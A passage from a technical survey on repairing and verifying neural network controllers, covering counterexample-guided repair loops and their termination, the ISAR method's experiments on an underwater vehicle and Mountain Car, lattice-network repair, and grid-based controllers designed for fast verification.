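The braking car in the earlier example is closing at 20 m/s and needs 40 m to stop closing, and c is the gap. If the controller starts full braking at a gap of 30 m, the lowest gap is −10 m in a simulation that lets the gap become negative. V is therefore already −10 at a gap of 60 m, while c is still 60. If the controller starts braking at 45 m instead, V rises to 5. An accurate critic would therefore output a negative value for the first controller while there is still time to brake.

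The method alternates between two updates. First, it trains the critic to give a negative value to every start state known to lead to a violation. Then it trains the controller to maximize return while keeping the critic's value for those states at or above zero. If the real runs from those states are still unsafe, both updates repeat. Once the runs are safe, a verifier or falsifier searches for new counterexamples. An inaccurate critic can lead to unnecessary rounds, but it can't produce a false proof, because the verifier checks the controller itself.

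The two updates can also cycle forever. Suppose controller A fails from some state, and the method changes it to controller B, which fails from the same state in a different way. If the critic now trains only on B's runs, it may stop rating A's behaviour as unsafe, and the next update can then restore A. To address this, Boetius and Leue keep A's unsafe runs in the critic's training data. They did not test the method experimentally, so it is unclear whether a critic can be accurate enough to guide the repair of a real controller.

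### Where termination is proved and where it fails

Boetius and colleagues analysed whether the loop for a single network always ends. They assumed that the verifier always returns the worst violation and that retraining always finds a minimiser.

They proved that the loop terminates when s(net_θ(x)) is linear in x and the inputs form a closed, bounded polytope. This covers linear regression, linear support vector machines (a type of classifier) and deep linear networks, which have several layers but no activation functions. The worst violation of a linear function always lies at one of the polytope's finitely many corners. If the verifier returns a corner that is already on the list, the retrained model meets the specification there. Since no other input is worse, the model meets it everywhere and the loop stops. A box with five inputs has 32 corners, so the loop can collect at most 32 counterexamples.

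The argument also works for linear classifiers and for a single ReLU or sigmoid neuron, if the inputs form a box and the specification is linear. When one input changes and the others stay fixed, the output never switches between rising and falling, so the worst violation occurs at at least one corner of the box. If several inputs tie for worst, the verifier must choose one that is a corner.

The loop can run forever if the inputs are unbounded. Boetius and colleagues construct a network with one input x, one weight θ and two outputs, max(0, −θ) and max(0, θ − x). The outputs must add up to at least 1 for every real number x. The first output is also the performance measure J, which should be as small as possible.

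The only optimal repair is θ = −1, which makes the first output 1. But J is lower, at zero, for every θ ≥ 0, and a large enough positive θ satisfies any finite list of counterexamples. Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0, where both outputs are zero. Retraining can choose θ = 1, but then x = 1 violates the specification. Setting θ = 2 fixes that violation but leaves one at x = 2. The weight keeps growing, moving further from the correct value of −1.

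If x could only lie between 0 and 10, θ = 11 would satisfy the specification everywhere and the loop would end. Specifications for real controllers usually have bounded inputs too, so this construction doesn't settle the most important case. For neural networks with bounded inputs, Boetius and colleagues could neither prove that the loop always ends nor find a case where it doesn't. The corner argument fails because, with hidden layers, the worst violation can lie anywhere inside the box and can move whenever the weights change.

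### The worst violation, any violation or a fast search

Most verifiers are early-exit, meaning they stop at the first violation they find. Boetius and colleagues proved that the loop may then never end, even for a linear model with bounded inputs. In their example, the output θ − x must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and retraining minimizes J = |θ|, so the solution is θ = 1. A verifier that returns the worst violation reports x = 1, and one round of retraining solves the problem. An early-exit verifier could instead report 1/6, 1/4, 3/10 and so on, approaching 1/2 but never reaching it. Each round of retraining raises θ just enough to fix the latest input, so θ also stays below 1/2 and never reaches 1.

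To measure how much this matters in practice, they repaired 34 ACAS Xu networks that broke rule 2, which covers a distant, slow intruder. They also made a digit classifier robust to small changes on 50 groups of 25 images, and repaired small networks for predicting particle collisions and for looking up database entries. They compared the two kinds of verifier with two falsifiers, the gradient-based BIM and SpecAttack. When a falsifier found no more counterexamples, an early-exit verifier took over. The time limit was three hours for each ACAS Xu network or group of digit images and one hour for the others.

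| Search for counterexamples | ACAS Xu | Digits | Collisions | Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst violation | 28 of 34 | 96% | 90% | 92% |
| Any violation | 34 of 34 | 100% | 90% | 92% |
| BIM, then any violation | not used | 100% | 89% | 94% |
| SpecAttack, then any violation | 34 of 34 | 100% | 88% | 90% |

According to Boetius and colleagues' conference talk, using the worst violation on ACAS Xu led to fewer rounds in 79% of cases, but the early-exit verifier was faster overall in 97%. For the digits, the figures were 56% and 86%. Searching for the worst violation took more time than the reduction in rounds saved. All six ACAS Xu failures were timeouts.

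On the digits, BIM was about ten times faster than the early-exit verifier and sometimes found larger violations. Using BIM first gave the fastest repair in 70% of cases. On ACAS Xu, BIM generally found no counterexamples. SpecAttack did find them, also about ten times faster than the verifier, but the whole repair benefited less because SpecAttack sometimes led to more rounds or slower final checks.

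The choice of search hardly affected how well the repaired networks worked. On ACAS Xu, the median agreement with the original network was 99.6% for all three searches, measured on a grid of more than 24 million inputs that excluded counterexamples. With the early-exit verifier, the lowest agreement was 96.4%. For networks of this size, it makes sense to start with a fast search and then use an early-exit verifier for the proof.

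An intermediate option is to find any violation and then search locally from it for the worst one nearby. *Hyperlyve* (2026) uses this approach with a verifier to train a neural Lyapunov function, a function of the state that decreases along every run and so proves that the system settles at a target. Its example is a pendulum with a neural network controller. Because the verifier is sound and complete, no spurious counterexamples enter the training data, and the loop can stop as soon as the function is valid.

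### Guarantees that depend on a margin

The loop in the early-exit example ends quickly if retraining must meet the specification with a margin. Suppose retraining must achieve θ − x ≥ 0.1 on every listed input, while the verifier still checks only θ − x ≥ 0. Every counterexample is larger than the current θ, so each round raises θ by more than 0.1. The loop therefore ends after at most ten rounds, whichever violations the verifier returns, but the final θ is slightly larger than necessary.

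The same reasoning applies to neural networks if their inputs and weights stay within fixed limits and retraining always achieves the margin. Correcting a violation by the full margin changes the output by at least that amount, so the weights must move at least some minimum distance. Every new set of weights must therefore be at least that far from all the earlier ones, and a bounded region can contain only finitely many such sets. SpecRepair uses such a margin, set to 0.0001 in these experiments. But the possible number of rounds grows exponentially with the number of weights, so the argument doesn't guarantee that a repair will finish in a practical amount of time. Gradient descent may also fail to achieve the margin.

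Simpler models have practical limits on the number of rounds. Ravanbakhsh and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Learning Lyapunov (Potential) Functions from Counterexamples and Demonstrations*, build a Lyapunov function as a weighted sum of r fixed terms. Each counterexample rules out part of the space of possible weights. The method always tries the centre of the largest ellipsoid that fits in the remaining space, so each failure removes at least a fraction 1/r of the volume. The number of rounds grows only with r², provided the solutions fill more than a minimum volume. *Learning fixed-complexity polyhedral Lyapunov functions from counterexamples* (2022) drops that condition, and its algorithm always terminates, but it may report failure when the only valid functions would stop working after a tiny change. These volume arguments don't carry over directly to neural networks, because the weights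 that satisfy a list of counterexamples need not form a convex set.

*Neurosymbolic Synthesis of Contraction Metrics with Certified Verification* (Preciado, 2026) analyses a loop that learns a contraction metric, a certificate that nearby runs of a system converge. The verifier tests a grid of N states. To cover the states in between, it requires a margin of Lτ, where L limits how fast the tested quantity can change and τ is the greatest distance from any state to the grid. If the training margin is at least as large as the highest possible Lτ and retraining always satisfies every collected constraint, each rejection adds a constraint at a new grid point, so the loop ends after at most N additions. Preciado notes that N can be enormous and that the proof doesn't cover the gradient-based training used in practice.

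A training margin that is too small can stall the loop. Suppose training requires a value of at most −0.1, the verifier requires at most −0.2 at every grid point, and the current candidate gives −0.15 everywhere. The candidate is valid, but the verifier rejects it. The training loss is already zero at every state, so adding points doesn't change the candidate, and the verifier rejects it again in the next round. Closed-loop verifiers that over-approximate can also stall the loop by returning spurious counterexamples, on which the controller already behaves correctly.

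We can refine the grid or raise the training margin above the verifier's requirement. Raising the margin may fail because retraining can increase L, which raises the required margin. Some runs in Preciado's experiments diverged this way. Training on the verifier's bounds instead of single points avoids the mismatch, because the loss stays positive until the verifier can prove the result.

### Whether loops stop in practice

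Despite these theoretical results, the loop usually stops in practice. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025) notes that the approach "surprisingly works on numerous and diverse problems", including the synthesis of Lyapunov functions and barrier certificates. In Boetius and colleagues' experiments, no repair needed an exceptionally high number of rounds, even with the early-exit verifier, which they had proved can lead to endless runs. When repairs failed, it was because time ran out or because retraining could not fix the counterexamples already found.

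This is good evidence that endless sequences of new counterexamples are rare for small networks checked one decision at a time. The largest networks in those experiments had only a few hundred neurons, and a run that hit the time limit may have been either slow or endless. None of the experiments involved a closed loop, where each check is harder.

A failed loop also doesn't prove that repair is impossible. Boetius and colleagues tested this on 100 linear models from the database task, where checking the corners turns the whole repair into a quadratic program that can be solved exactly. With the stricter of two error limits, this direct method produced a correct model in 72% of cases, compared with 58% for SpecRepair's loop, limited to two rounds, and 30% for another loop, Ouroboros, limited to five. Both loops missed repairs that existed, even though termination is guaranteed for linear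 models under ideal conditions.

Success also depends on the starting point. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) trains a controller together with a Lyapunov function and finds that, without a good initialisation, counterexamples "accumulate through the training causing failure". It therefore trains until almost every sampled run reaches the target before starting the counterexample loop. *Counterexample-Guided Synthesis of Robust Discrete-Time Control Barrier Functions* (2025) sets a time limit and counts the attempt as unsuccessful if the loop hasn't finished by then. Repair usually has a better starting point, because the controller already works in most states, but it still needs a time limit and a plan for controllers that exceed it.

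## An underwater vehicle: repair that keeps verified start states

A counterexample-guided loop collects the inputs on which a controller failed but does not protect the start states from which it already succeeded. The controller uses the same weights for every start state, so correcting its behavior from one can make it fail from another. This matters most for a controller already in use, because its operators may rely on the start states that have passed verification.

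*Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* therefore makes preservation a constraint. It divides the start set into regions and runs a sound verifier on each one. It also simulates 100 random start states per region. A region is verified if it passes the verifier and failing if at least one simulated run violates the specification. The remaining regions are undecided, because the verifier can't prove them safe and the simulations find no failure. With π for the old controller and π′ for the new one, the problem is:

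maximise the number of failing regions that π′ repairs, subject to: every region verified for π is also verified for π′

Unlike the repair problems described so far, this one doesn't require the new controller to meet the specification everywhere. The old controller already satisfies the constraint, so a solution always exists, although that solution may repair nothing. Undecided regions are neither protected nor targeted for repair.

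### Scoring a run by its margin

To improve a failing run gradually, a search needs a measure of how badly the run failed. The robustness score of signal temporal logic provides one. If the task is to stay above a limit throughout the run, the score is the smallest margin at any moment. If the task is to reach a goal eventually, the score is the largest margin at any moment, because reaching the goal once is enough. When "and" joins two requirements, the score is the lower of their two scores. A negative score means the run fails.

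The main test case is a simulated underwater vehicle that scans a pipe. For 30 s, its distance y from the pipe must stay between 10 and 50 m. The score of a run is therefore:

ρ = min over t of min(y(t) − 10, 50 − y(t))

A run that comes no closer than 12 m scores 2, and one that comes as close as 9.8 m scores −0.2. For a task like this, Boetius and Leue's safety critic learns to predict the same score, but here a simulation computes it directly.

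The vehicle moves at a constant 0.4855 m/s. A network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons receives the vehicle's distance and heading relative to the pipe and chooses how far to turn. Runs start 12 to 22 m from the pipe, at headings of 10 to 30 degrees. The vehicle covers only about 15 m in 30 s, so from these starts it can violate the 10 m minimum distance from the pipe but cannot reach the 50 m maximum. Steps of 0.1 m and 1 degree divide the start set into 100 × 20 = 2,000 regions.

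### Random changes with a check on protected starts

The repair algorithm, Incremental Simulated Annealing Repair (ISAR), works as follows:

1. Verify every region and simulate 100 start states in each.
2. Choose the failing region with the highest average score, since it should be the easiest to repair.
3. Search for new weights that raise the scores of its failing samples while every protected sample still succeeds.
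4. Simulate the samples in the other failing regions again. Protect every region that no longer fails, then return to step 2.
5. When progress stalls, verify every region again.

The search in step 3 maximises:

E(θ) = (average of ρ over the failing samples) + λ · (average of log ρ over the protected samples)

The second term is a logarithmic barrier. The logarithm falls without limit as a score approaches zero, so the objective drops when the search pushes protected runs towards failure. Negative scores have no logarithm, so ISAR uses a fixed value such as −1000 instead. λ is 1 in the experiments.

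The barrier alone can't protect every sample. The vehicle's 141 verified regions contain 14,100 samples, so a single new failure lowers the average by only about 1000/14,100 = 0.07. Raising the average score of the failing samples by a little more than 7 cm would offset this. ISAR therefore also rejects any new weights that give a protected sample a negative score. The barrier still has an effect across many runs, since moving all the protected runs from a margin of 2 m to 3 m, for example, adds 0.41 to E.

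To find new weights, ISAR uses simulated annealing, a random search that sometimes accepts a worse result in order to escape a local optimum. Each iteration adds a small random number to every weight. If E rises, the search accepts the change, provided that the protected samples pass. If E falls by an amount d, it accepts the change with probability exp(−d/τ), under the same condition. The temperature τ starts at 1 and shrinks by 5% per iteration. A fall of 0.5 therefore has a 61% chance of acceptance at first and about 0.15% after 50 iterations. (The published formula has the opposite sign in the exponent, which would accept every worse result.)

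Verification is done only at the beginning and end because it is so slow. *Repairing neural network-based control policies with safety preservation* (Lu, Cleaveland and colleagues, 2025), the journal version of the work, reports an average of 360 s per region for the vehicle. Verifying all 2,000 regions would take about 200 processor-hours, while the whole repair took 26 minutes.

During the search, protection therefore depends entirely on samples. New weights could make a start state between two samples fail, or leave a region safe but harder for the verifier to prove. The final verification would detect that a region is no longer proven safe, but ISAR has no step for recovering the proof. Lu and colleagues suggest using more samples or a larger λ if this happens. It did not happen in their two experiments.

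### What the repairs kept and lost

The second experiment uses Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car must climb out of a valley within 110 time steps. The car's engine is too weak for it to drive straight up the hill on the right, so it usually has to back up the left slope first to gain momentum. The score is the largest value of x − 0.45, where x is the car's position and 0.45 is the goal position. The controller has two hidden layers of 16 neurons, and the start set has 900 regions of position and speed.

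Both experiments compared ISAR with gradient ascent and with simulated annealing that had no barrier and no check on protected samples.

| System and method | Verified | Undecided | Failing | Verified regions lost | Failing regions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle, before repair | 141 | 963 | 896 | – | – |
| Vehicle, gradient ascent | 141 | 963 | 896 | 0 | 0 |
| Vehicle, unprotected annealing | 132 | 1,702 | 166 | 9 | 730 (81.4%) |
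| Vehicle, ISAR | 173 | 1,661 | 166 | 0 | 730 (81.4%) |
| Mountain Car, before repair | 366 | 11 | 523 | – | – |
| Mountain Car, gradient ascent | 366 | 11 | 523 | 0 | 0 |
| Mountain Car, unprotected annealing | 485 | 52 | 363 | 29 | 189 (36.1%) |
| Mountain Car, ISAR | 469 | 21 | 410 | 0 | 123 (23.5%) |

Gradient ascent used the barrier and the check, with three step sizes. On the vehicle, every step made at least one protected sample fail, so the check rejected it. A rejected step leaves the weights unchanged, so the gradient points the same way on the next attempt, whereas annealing can draw another random change.

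The vehicle's original failures were small, with the worst sampled run in a failing region crossing the limit by 24 cm on average. ISAR raised the average worst score over all regions from 1.49 to 4.51 m, slightly more than the 4.27 m that unprotected annealing reached. A run can't score more than its margin at the start, which averages about 7 m over these regions.

However, "repaired" here means only that none of the 100 samples in a region fails. ISAR increased the number of verified regions for the vehicle by 32, so at most 32 of the 730 repaired regions were newly proven safe. If 1% of the start states in a region still failed, 100 random samples would miss all of them 37% of the time. The chance of missing them may be higher here, because ISAR chose the weights using these same samples. It is also possible that most of the unproven regions are safe but the verifier's bounds are too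 loose to prove it.

On Mountain Car, most repaired regions did gain a proof. ISAR added 103 verified regions, at least 102 of which had been failing before. Before repair, the verifier had left only 11 regions undecided, compared with 963 for the vehicle. The value of a clean set of samples therefore depends on the system and on how well the verifier handles it.

Unprotected annealing repaired 730 of the vehicle's 896 failing regions and left 166 failing in total, so none of the nine regions that lost their proofs contained a failing sample. ISAR's check on samples would therefore have accepted this final network, at least for the originally verified regions. The barrier may have helped protected runs keep their proofs by keeping those runs further from the limit, but one result per method can't rule out chance. On Mountain Car, by contrast, at least 18 of the 29 regions that lost their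 proofs contained real failures.

ISAR did not protect undecided regions. On Mountain Car, it repaired 123 of 523 failing regions, which should have left 400, but 410 were failing afterwards. Every verified region stayed verified, so the ten new failures must have come from the 11 undecided regions. The claim in *Repairing Learning-Enabled Controllers While Preserving What Works* that a repair introduces no new errors therefore holds only for protected regions.

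Protecting verified regions also left fewer regions verified overall on Mountain Car. Unprotected annealing repaired 66 more regions than ISAR and finished with 16 more verified. The larger total may be better for a controller that nobody has deployed yet. But if people already rely on particular verified start states, verifying others doesn't make up for losing those.

Neither version of the work computes the losing set, so it is unclear how many of the remaining failures any controller could avoid. On the vehicle, ISAR and unprotected annealing both stopped with 166 regions still failing, and one of the reinforcement-learning methods in the journal version repaired almost the same share, 81.3%. This suggests that many of the remaining starts may fail under any controller, or at least under any network of this size.

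### Comparison with other ways to retrain

The journal version adds five alternatives. Two use reinforcement learning with the robustness score as the reward. STLGym stores the run so far in order to compute the score, while F-MDP adds a flag to the state that records, for example, whether the car has gained enough momentum. Lu and colleagues combined each with three learning algorithms, A2C, PPO and SAC.

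On the vehicle, A2C and PPO repaired between 69.5% and 81.3% of the failing regions, but some previously verified regions were no longer verified. These lay in the corner of the start set furthest from the failures, where the new training had no data. With F-MDP, the total number of verified regions rose considerably despite these losses. SAC changed almost nothing on the vehicle. On Mountain Car, SAC repaired 23.9% of the failing regions with STLGym and 27.3% with F-MDP, at least as many as ISAR, but 89.1% of the previously verified regions were no longer verified.

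Two other methods imitate a model predictive controller (MPC). One treats repair as a mixed-integer program, like Ma and colleagues' ProF, but with a quadratic objective. It minimises the original training loss while keeping the network's outputs within safety limits. Majd, Zhou and colleagues introduced this method in *Local repair of neural networks using optimization* (2021), and *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair* (2023) used it to control prosthetic limbs. Lu and colleagues applied it to the last layer only. The other method retrains all the layers and is meant to change the weights as little as possible.

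Neither imitation method lost a verified region on the vehicle, but both repaired fewer regions than ISAR. On Mountain Car they repaired only 4.8% and 6.7% of the failing regions and lost about 90% of the verified ones. The MPC teacher had rescued only two of 8,173 failing starts, which left 220 training examples. The Mountain Car result therefore reflects the teacher more than imitation in general, and a better planner could have produced a different result.

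The fifth alternative is a shield in which an MPC overrides the network when a run seems likely to fail. The shield rescued 26.6% of the vehicle's failing samples but made 4.9% of the successful ones fail. On Mountain Car, it rescued 3.1% of the failing samples and wrongly intervened in 41.8% of the successful runs. Its predictions became unreliable over the long horizon, so it overrode actions that would have worked. By the same measure, ISAR repaired 81.9% of the vehicle's failing samples and 15.1% of Mountain Car's, without making any successful ones fail.

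ISAR's protection takes most of its computing time. Without protection, repair time fell from 1,560 s to 27 s on the vehicle and from 360 s to 15 s on Mountain Car. In the worst case, the work grows with the square of the number of regions, because each repair has to simulate all the protected regions again. Halving the width of the regions in both directions creates four times as many regions and up to 16 times as much work. Both test cases vary only two start coordinates. A system that varies six, with ten intervals per coordinate, would need a million regions.

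Changing every weight also makes all this checking necessary, because any action may change. Kresse and colleagues instead patch the controller only in regions that their reachability analysis visits.

### Preservation by proof in a lattice network

ISAR checks only at the end whether its protected regions still have proofs. *Safe-by-Repair* (Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry, 2021) makes the proof part of the repair. Its method starts with a set of states from which the controller is known to be safe for T steps, and one counterexample outside that set. It looks for a small weight change that corrects the counterexample and keeps the whole set safe.

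The method requires a two-level lattice network, a type of ReLU network that arranges linear functions in groups. It takes the minimum within each group and then the maximum of those minimums:

u(x) = max over groups j of [min over i in group j of ℓᵢ(x)], where ℓᵢ(x) = wᵢx + bᵢ

Each linear function in a lattice network has its own weights, so one can identify which weights to correct from the function that is active at the counterexample. In an ordinary network, by contrast, a single weight usually affects many linear pieces.

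Suppose one group contains ℓ₁ = x and ℓ₂ = 4 − x, and another contains only ℓ₃ = 1. At x = 2.5, the first group gives min(2.5, 1.5) = 1.5, which exceeds ℓ₃, so ℓ₂ determines the output. If the output there must be at most 0.5, we can change ℓ₂ to 3 − x. The first group then gives 0.5, but ℓ₃ is larger, so the output is 1. We must also lower ℓ₃ to 0.5, which changes the output at distant points such as x = 0, where ℓ₃ was already active.

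The method solves these two parts separately. The first optimisation corrects the active function, and the second adjusts the others so that the corrected function stays active at the counterexample. If the action enters the dynamics linearly, both problems are convex, so any local optimum is also a global one.

To keep the original set safe, both optimisations limit the size of the weights. Let β be an upper limit on how far the state can move in the first step, and L a limit on how much longer each step can be than the one before. No run from the safe set can reach the unsafe set within T steps if:

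β(1 + L + L² + … + Lᵀ) < distance between the safe set and the unsafe set

Smaller weights give smaller values of β and L, so the optimisation can enforce this condition without running a verifier again. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so the method may find no solution even when a safe repair exists.

Santa Cruz and colleagues tested the method on a simulated car that moves at 0.3 m/s and must keep its y-coordinate at or below 3 m. The network had 50 linear functions in ten groups. They corrupted 25 of its 1,850 training examples so that it would steer into the unsafe set. From y = 2.999 m, the faulty controller crossed the limit after two steps of 0.01 s. The two optimisations took 8.4 s in total, and the repaired car stayed safe for all 50 simulated steps.

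This example hardly tests preservation. The safe set is 3.25 m from the unsafe set, and the car travels only about 2 cm in the seven steps the proof covers, so no controller could have violated the guarantee. The bound is also extremely loose, since it allows for up to 3.25 m of movement. With the experiment's β = 0.0865, it can't cover more than 36 steps, about a third of a second, because L is at least 1 for this car, whereas the car needs more than ten seconds to reach the unsafe set.

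The repair would also be hard to perform on a real car. At the counterexample, the printed weights change the turning rate from about 0.5 to −9.9 radians per second, which is more than one and a half rotations per second. The optimisation has no explicit limit on the action, and only a very sharp turn can keep the car out when it is 1 mm from the boundary. An earlier correction would have been gentler, but the method changes the action at the given counterexample and doesn't search backwards for a better place to intervene.

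Santa Cruz and colleagues propose alternating the repair with a model checker, a program that searches for further violations, so that the controller becomes safe from more and more states. To protect a corrected state in later rounds, the method would have to add it to the safe set. In the car example, this would reduce the distance to the unsafe set from 3.25 m to 0.001 m. The first term of the bound, β, is already more than 80 times that distance, so the next repair would have no solution.

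## Controllers built to be cheap to verify and to verify again

Lu and colleagues verified the underwater vehicle's controller only before and after its repair, because each check took so long. If verification took seconds, a repair method could run it after every change.

Part of the computation in verification comes from neurons that are on for some inputs in a set and off for others, because a verifier may have to split each one into two cases. The number of such neurons matters more than the size of the network. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) expect a network with 1,000 ReLU neurons, 100 of which need splitting, to be much easier to verify than one with 200 that all need it.

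The rest comes from bounds that loosen at every step of a closed loop. *Taming Reachability Analysis of DNN-Controlled Systems via Abstraction-Based Training* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2022) shows this with Polar, a tool that replaces the network with a polynomial plus an error interval. On a system with two state variables, the error interval for the network was ±0.98 at the third step and ±4.47 at the fourth, while the intervals for the dynamics were only ±0.17 and ±0.46.

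### One action for each grid cell

A verifier doesn't need to bound the network at all if the controller outputs the same action everywhere in a known region. We can build this property in by dividing the range of each state variable into equal intervals, which cuts the state space into a grid of boxes, or cells. A fixed layer at the network's input then replaces each coordinate x with the two ends of its interval:

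l = L + ⌊(x − L)/d⌋ · d and u = l + d

Here L is the lowest possible value of x, d is the width of an interval, and ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down. With L = 0 and d = 0.1, the state (0.35, 0.25) becomes the four numbers 0.3, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.3. Every other state in the cell produces the same four numbers, so the rest of the network outputs the same action, however large it is. The verifier runs the network once per cell and needs bounds only for the physical motion. Standard reinforcement learning still works, provided that the first layer stays fixed. (A decision tree also assigns one action to each box, but its training decides where the boxes begin and end.)

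Jin, Tian and colleagues (2022), in *Trainify*, choose the grid during training:

1. Train the network on a coarse grid.
2. Build a graph with one node per cell. For each cell, compute a box that contains every state the system can reach from there in one step, and draw an arrow to each cell that the box overlaps.
3. Check the specification on the graph with a model checker. If it holds, stop.
4. Otherwise, split the cells where it fails and continue training on the finer grid.

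In the Mountain Car example, one cell covers positions from 0 to 0.2 and speeds from 0 to 0.02. With an action of 0.001, the next state has a position between 0 and 0.22 and a speed between −0.0035 and 0.0165, so the graph has arrows from the cell to its neighbours and to itself. Because of the arrow to itself, a path in the graph can stay in the cell forever. Such a path violates the requirement that the car must eventually reach the hilltop, even if the real car always leaves the cell.

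Trainify splits the cell without checking whether such a counterexample is real, which can cause unnecessary rounds of training. Halving the cell along all n variables would produce 2ⁿ cells, so Trainify splits it only along the variables that appear in the specification. The hilltop requirement involves only position, so the cell becomes two, with positions from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2.

Jin and colleagues tested Trainify on 16 combinations of network and specification across six control tasks, and all 16 passed. They also trained ordinary networks of the same sizes and checked them with Verisig 2.0, which proved eight cases, was inconclusive on two and did not support the specifications in the other six. Simulation found violations by the ordinary networks in three of the eight unproved cases and none by Trainify's networks.

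Trainify's verification time hardly depended on the size of the network. On Mountain Car, a check took 26.8 s with 16 neurons per layer and 29.1 s with 200, while Verisig took 45.5 s and 3,709 s on the ordinary networks. But Trainify was slower on B1, a benchmark with two state variables, where it took 89 s to check that the smaller network reaches its goal, compared with 4.6 s for Verisig. Trainify also runs a check in every round, and its figures are averages per round.

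Jin and colleagues measured return over 100 runs. Trainify's networks matched or slightly exceeded the ordinary ones in eight of ten comparisons. The other two were on B2, another two-variable benchmark, where Trainify's networks scored −29 against −26 and −27 against −24, about 12% worse. Jin and colleagues attribute the differences in return to floating-point error, but a gap this large probably has another cause. The ordinary B2 networks also missed the goal in some simulated runs, so their higher return doesn't mean they were better controllers.

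*Reinfier and Reintrainer* (2024) presents a later framework that also uses verification during training. The framework needed fewer training steps than Trainify on most tasks, but according to the paper, Trainify's verification should be faster because it never analyses the inside of the network.

### Constant and linear actions compared

Tian and colleagues use a fixed grid and compute reachable sets step by step. At each step, their tool BBReach cuts the current boxes along the cell boundaries, runs the network once for each piece to get a constant action, and bounds the piece's motion under that action. Suppose the cells are 0.1 wide and the current box covers 0.15 to 0.25 in one variable and 0.15 to 0.3 in the other. The grid cuts this box into four pieces, and each may receive a different action.

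BBReach merges boxes that overlap or lie close together so that they don't multiply at every step. Merging makes the computed set slightly larger, but in the experiments it kept the number of boxes small and stable, while the number grew rapidly without it.

*Boosting Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning via Piece-wise Linear Decision Neural Networks* (Tian, Zhi and colleagues, 2023) replaces the constant action in each cell with a linear formula:

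a = b + c₁x₁ + … + cₙxₙ

The network receives the cell and outputs the coefficients b, c₁, …, cₙ. The tool, LinCon, reads out the formula for each cell and passes the resulting system to an existing verifier, without approximating the network. A formula can follow the desired action more closely than a constant, so the grid can be coarser. To reach a set level of return, the linear version needed 1 cell on B1, 4 on B2 and 16 on cart-pole (a task in which a moving cart balances a pole), compared with 4, 100 and 254 for constant actions.

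The table gives verification times in seconds on one processor core. Polar and Verisig analysed ordinary networks, while BBReach and LinCon analysed networks trained with their own grids. "Tanh" is a smooth activation function, and 4×200 means four hidden layers of 200 neurons each. Tora is a cart on a spring with a rotating arm.

| Task and network | State variables | Verisig 2.0 | Polar | BBReach | LinCon |
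|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, ReLU 2×20 | 2 | not applicable | 3 | 42.9 | 2.11 |
| B5, tanh 4×200 | 3 | 1,443 | 157 | 8.2 | 3.29 |
| Tora, tanh 3×20 | 4 | 69 | 45 | 133.2 | 1.57 |
| Tora, tanh 4×100 | 4 | unfinished | unfinished | 112.3 | 1.75 |
| Cruise control, tanh 4×100 | 6 | 2,617 | 677 | 15.2 | not tested |
| Quadrotor, tanh 3×64 | 12 | unfinished | unfinished | not tested | 1,054 |

BBReach verified all 28 networks in its experiments, compared with 24 for Polar and 11 for Verisig, which does not support ReLU networks. Its advantage was greatest on large networks. Polar was faster on some small ones because BBReach's time depends mainly on how fine its grid is, and the cells on B1 are only 0.02 wide.

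The times are for separately trained controllers, so part of the difference may come from what each controller learned. The start sets are also small. On Tora, the start set is 0.02 or 0.03 wide in each variable, while a cell is 0.2 wide. A larger start set would spread over more cells and take longer to verify.

Both papers report returns as training curves. The curves for the grid-based and ordinary networks are similar, which suggests that the grids do not reduce performance much on these tasks.

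### How the number of cells grows

The grid makes the size of the network almost irrelevant, but it scales poorly with the number of state variables. Like the regions that ISAR protects, the cells multiply with every variable. Ten intervals per variable make a million cells with six variables and a trillion with twelve. The network doesn't have to store a separate action for each cell, and finding the cell for a given state takes only a few operations per variable. Verification becomes difficult when the reachable set spreads over many cells. A box that crosses one boundary in each of n variables splits into 2ⁿ pieces, which is 64 with six variables and 4,096 with twelve. Tian and colleagues acknowledge that the number of reachable boxes may grow exponentially in the worst case.

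In practice, the growth in cells depends on how many variables need dividing. Constant actions on the 12-variable quadrotor needed 412 cells. Dividing every variable just once would have produced 4,096 cells, so that grid must have left some variables undivided.

The linear version reached the required return on the quadrotor with only one cell. Its controller was a single linear formula for each of the three control inputs, with 39 coefficients in total, and the network served only to find them during training. This result shows that a linear controller is good enough for this task, but it is little evidence of how grids scale to twelve variables. LinCon verified 15 control steps, whereas Polar and Verisig reached the two-hour limit after two steps. Newer tools have narrowed the gap. CROWN-Reach verified an ordinary network on a 12-variable quadrotor in the 2026 competition.

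The action can also jump at the boundary between two cells. Tian and colleagues print the four linear formulas of one controller trained on B2. At the point where the four cells meet, the formulas give actions between −0.17 and −0.30, so the jumps there are small. When they added noise to the measured state, return fell about as fast as with ordinary networks. Jin and colleagues found that keeping the action constant within each cell can help with small amounts of noise, because a slightly wrong measurement often falls in the same cell as the true state and leaves the action unchanged.

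### Neurons that stay on or stay off

An ordinary network without a grid also becomes easier to verify if fewer of its neurons can switch between active and inactive. Xiao and colleagues call a ReLU neuron stable on a set of inputs if its own input keeps the same sign throughout the set. A verifier needs to consider only one case for each stable neuron.

Their method adds a term to the training loss for each neuron. With l and u as lower and upper bounds on the neuron's input, the term is:

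−tanh(1 + l · u)

If the bounds are 0.5 and 2, the neuron is always on, and the term is −tanh(2) ≈ −0.96. If they are −1 and 2, the neuron can switch, and the term rises to −tanh(−1) ≈ 0.76. Gradient descent therefore pushes the two bounds towards the same side of zero. Training computes the bounds with interval arithmetic, which is fast but loose, so it may penalize some neurons that are already stable, but it will not miss any that can switch.

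The experiments used image classifiers. For handwritten digits, the verifier had to prove that changing each pixel by up to 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1, could not change the answer. With a network trained on deliberately altered images, it proved this for 19 of 100 test images and took about 50 minutes per image. Setting many weights to zero raised the share of images verified to 89.13% and reduced the mean time to 11.7 s. Removing some neurons as well brought the figures to 91.58% and 6.4 s, and adding the stability loss brought them to 94.33% and 0.49 s. Across the experiments, the stability loss made verification 4 to 13 times faster.

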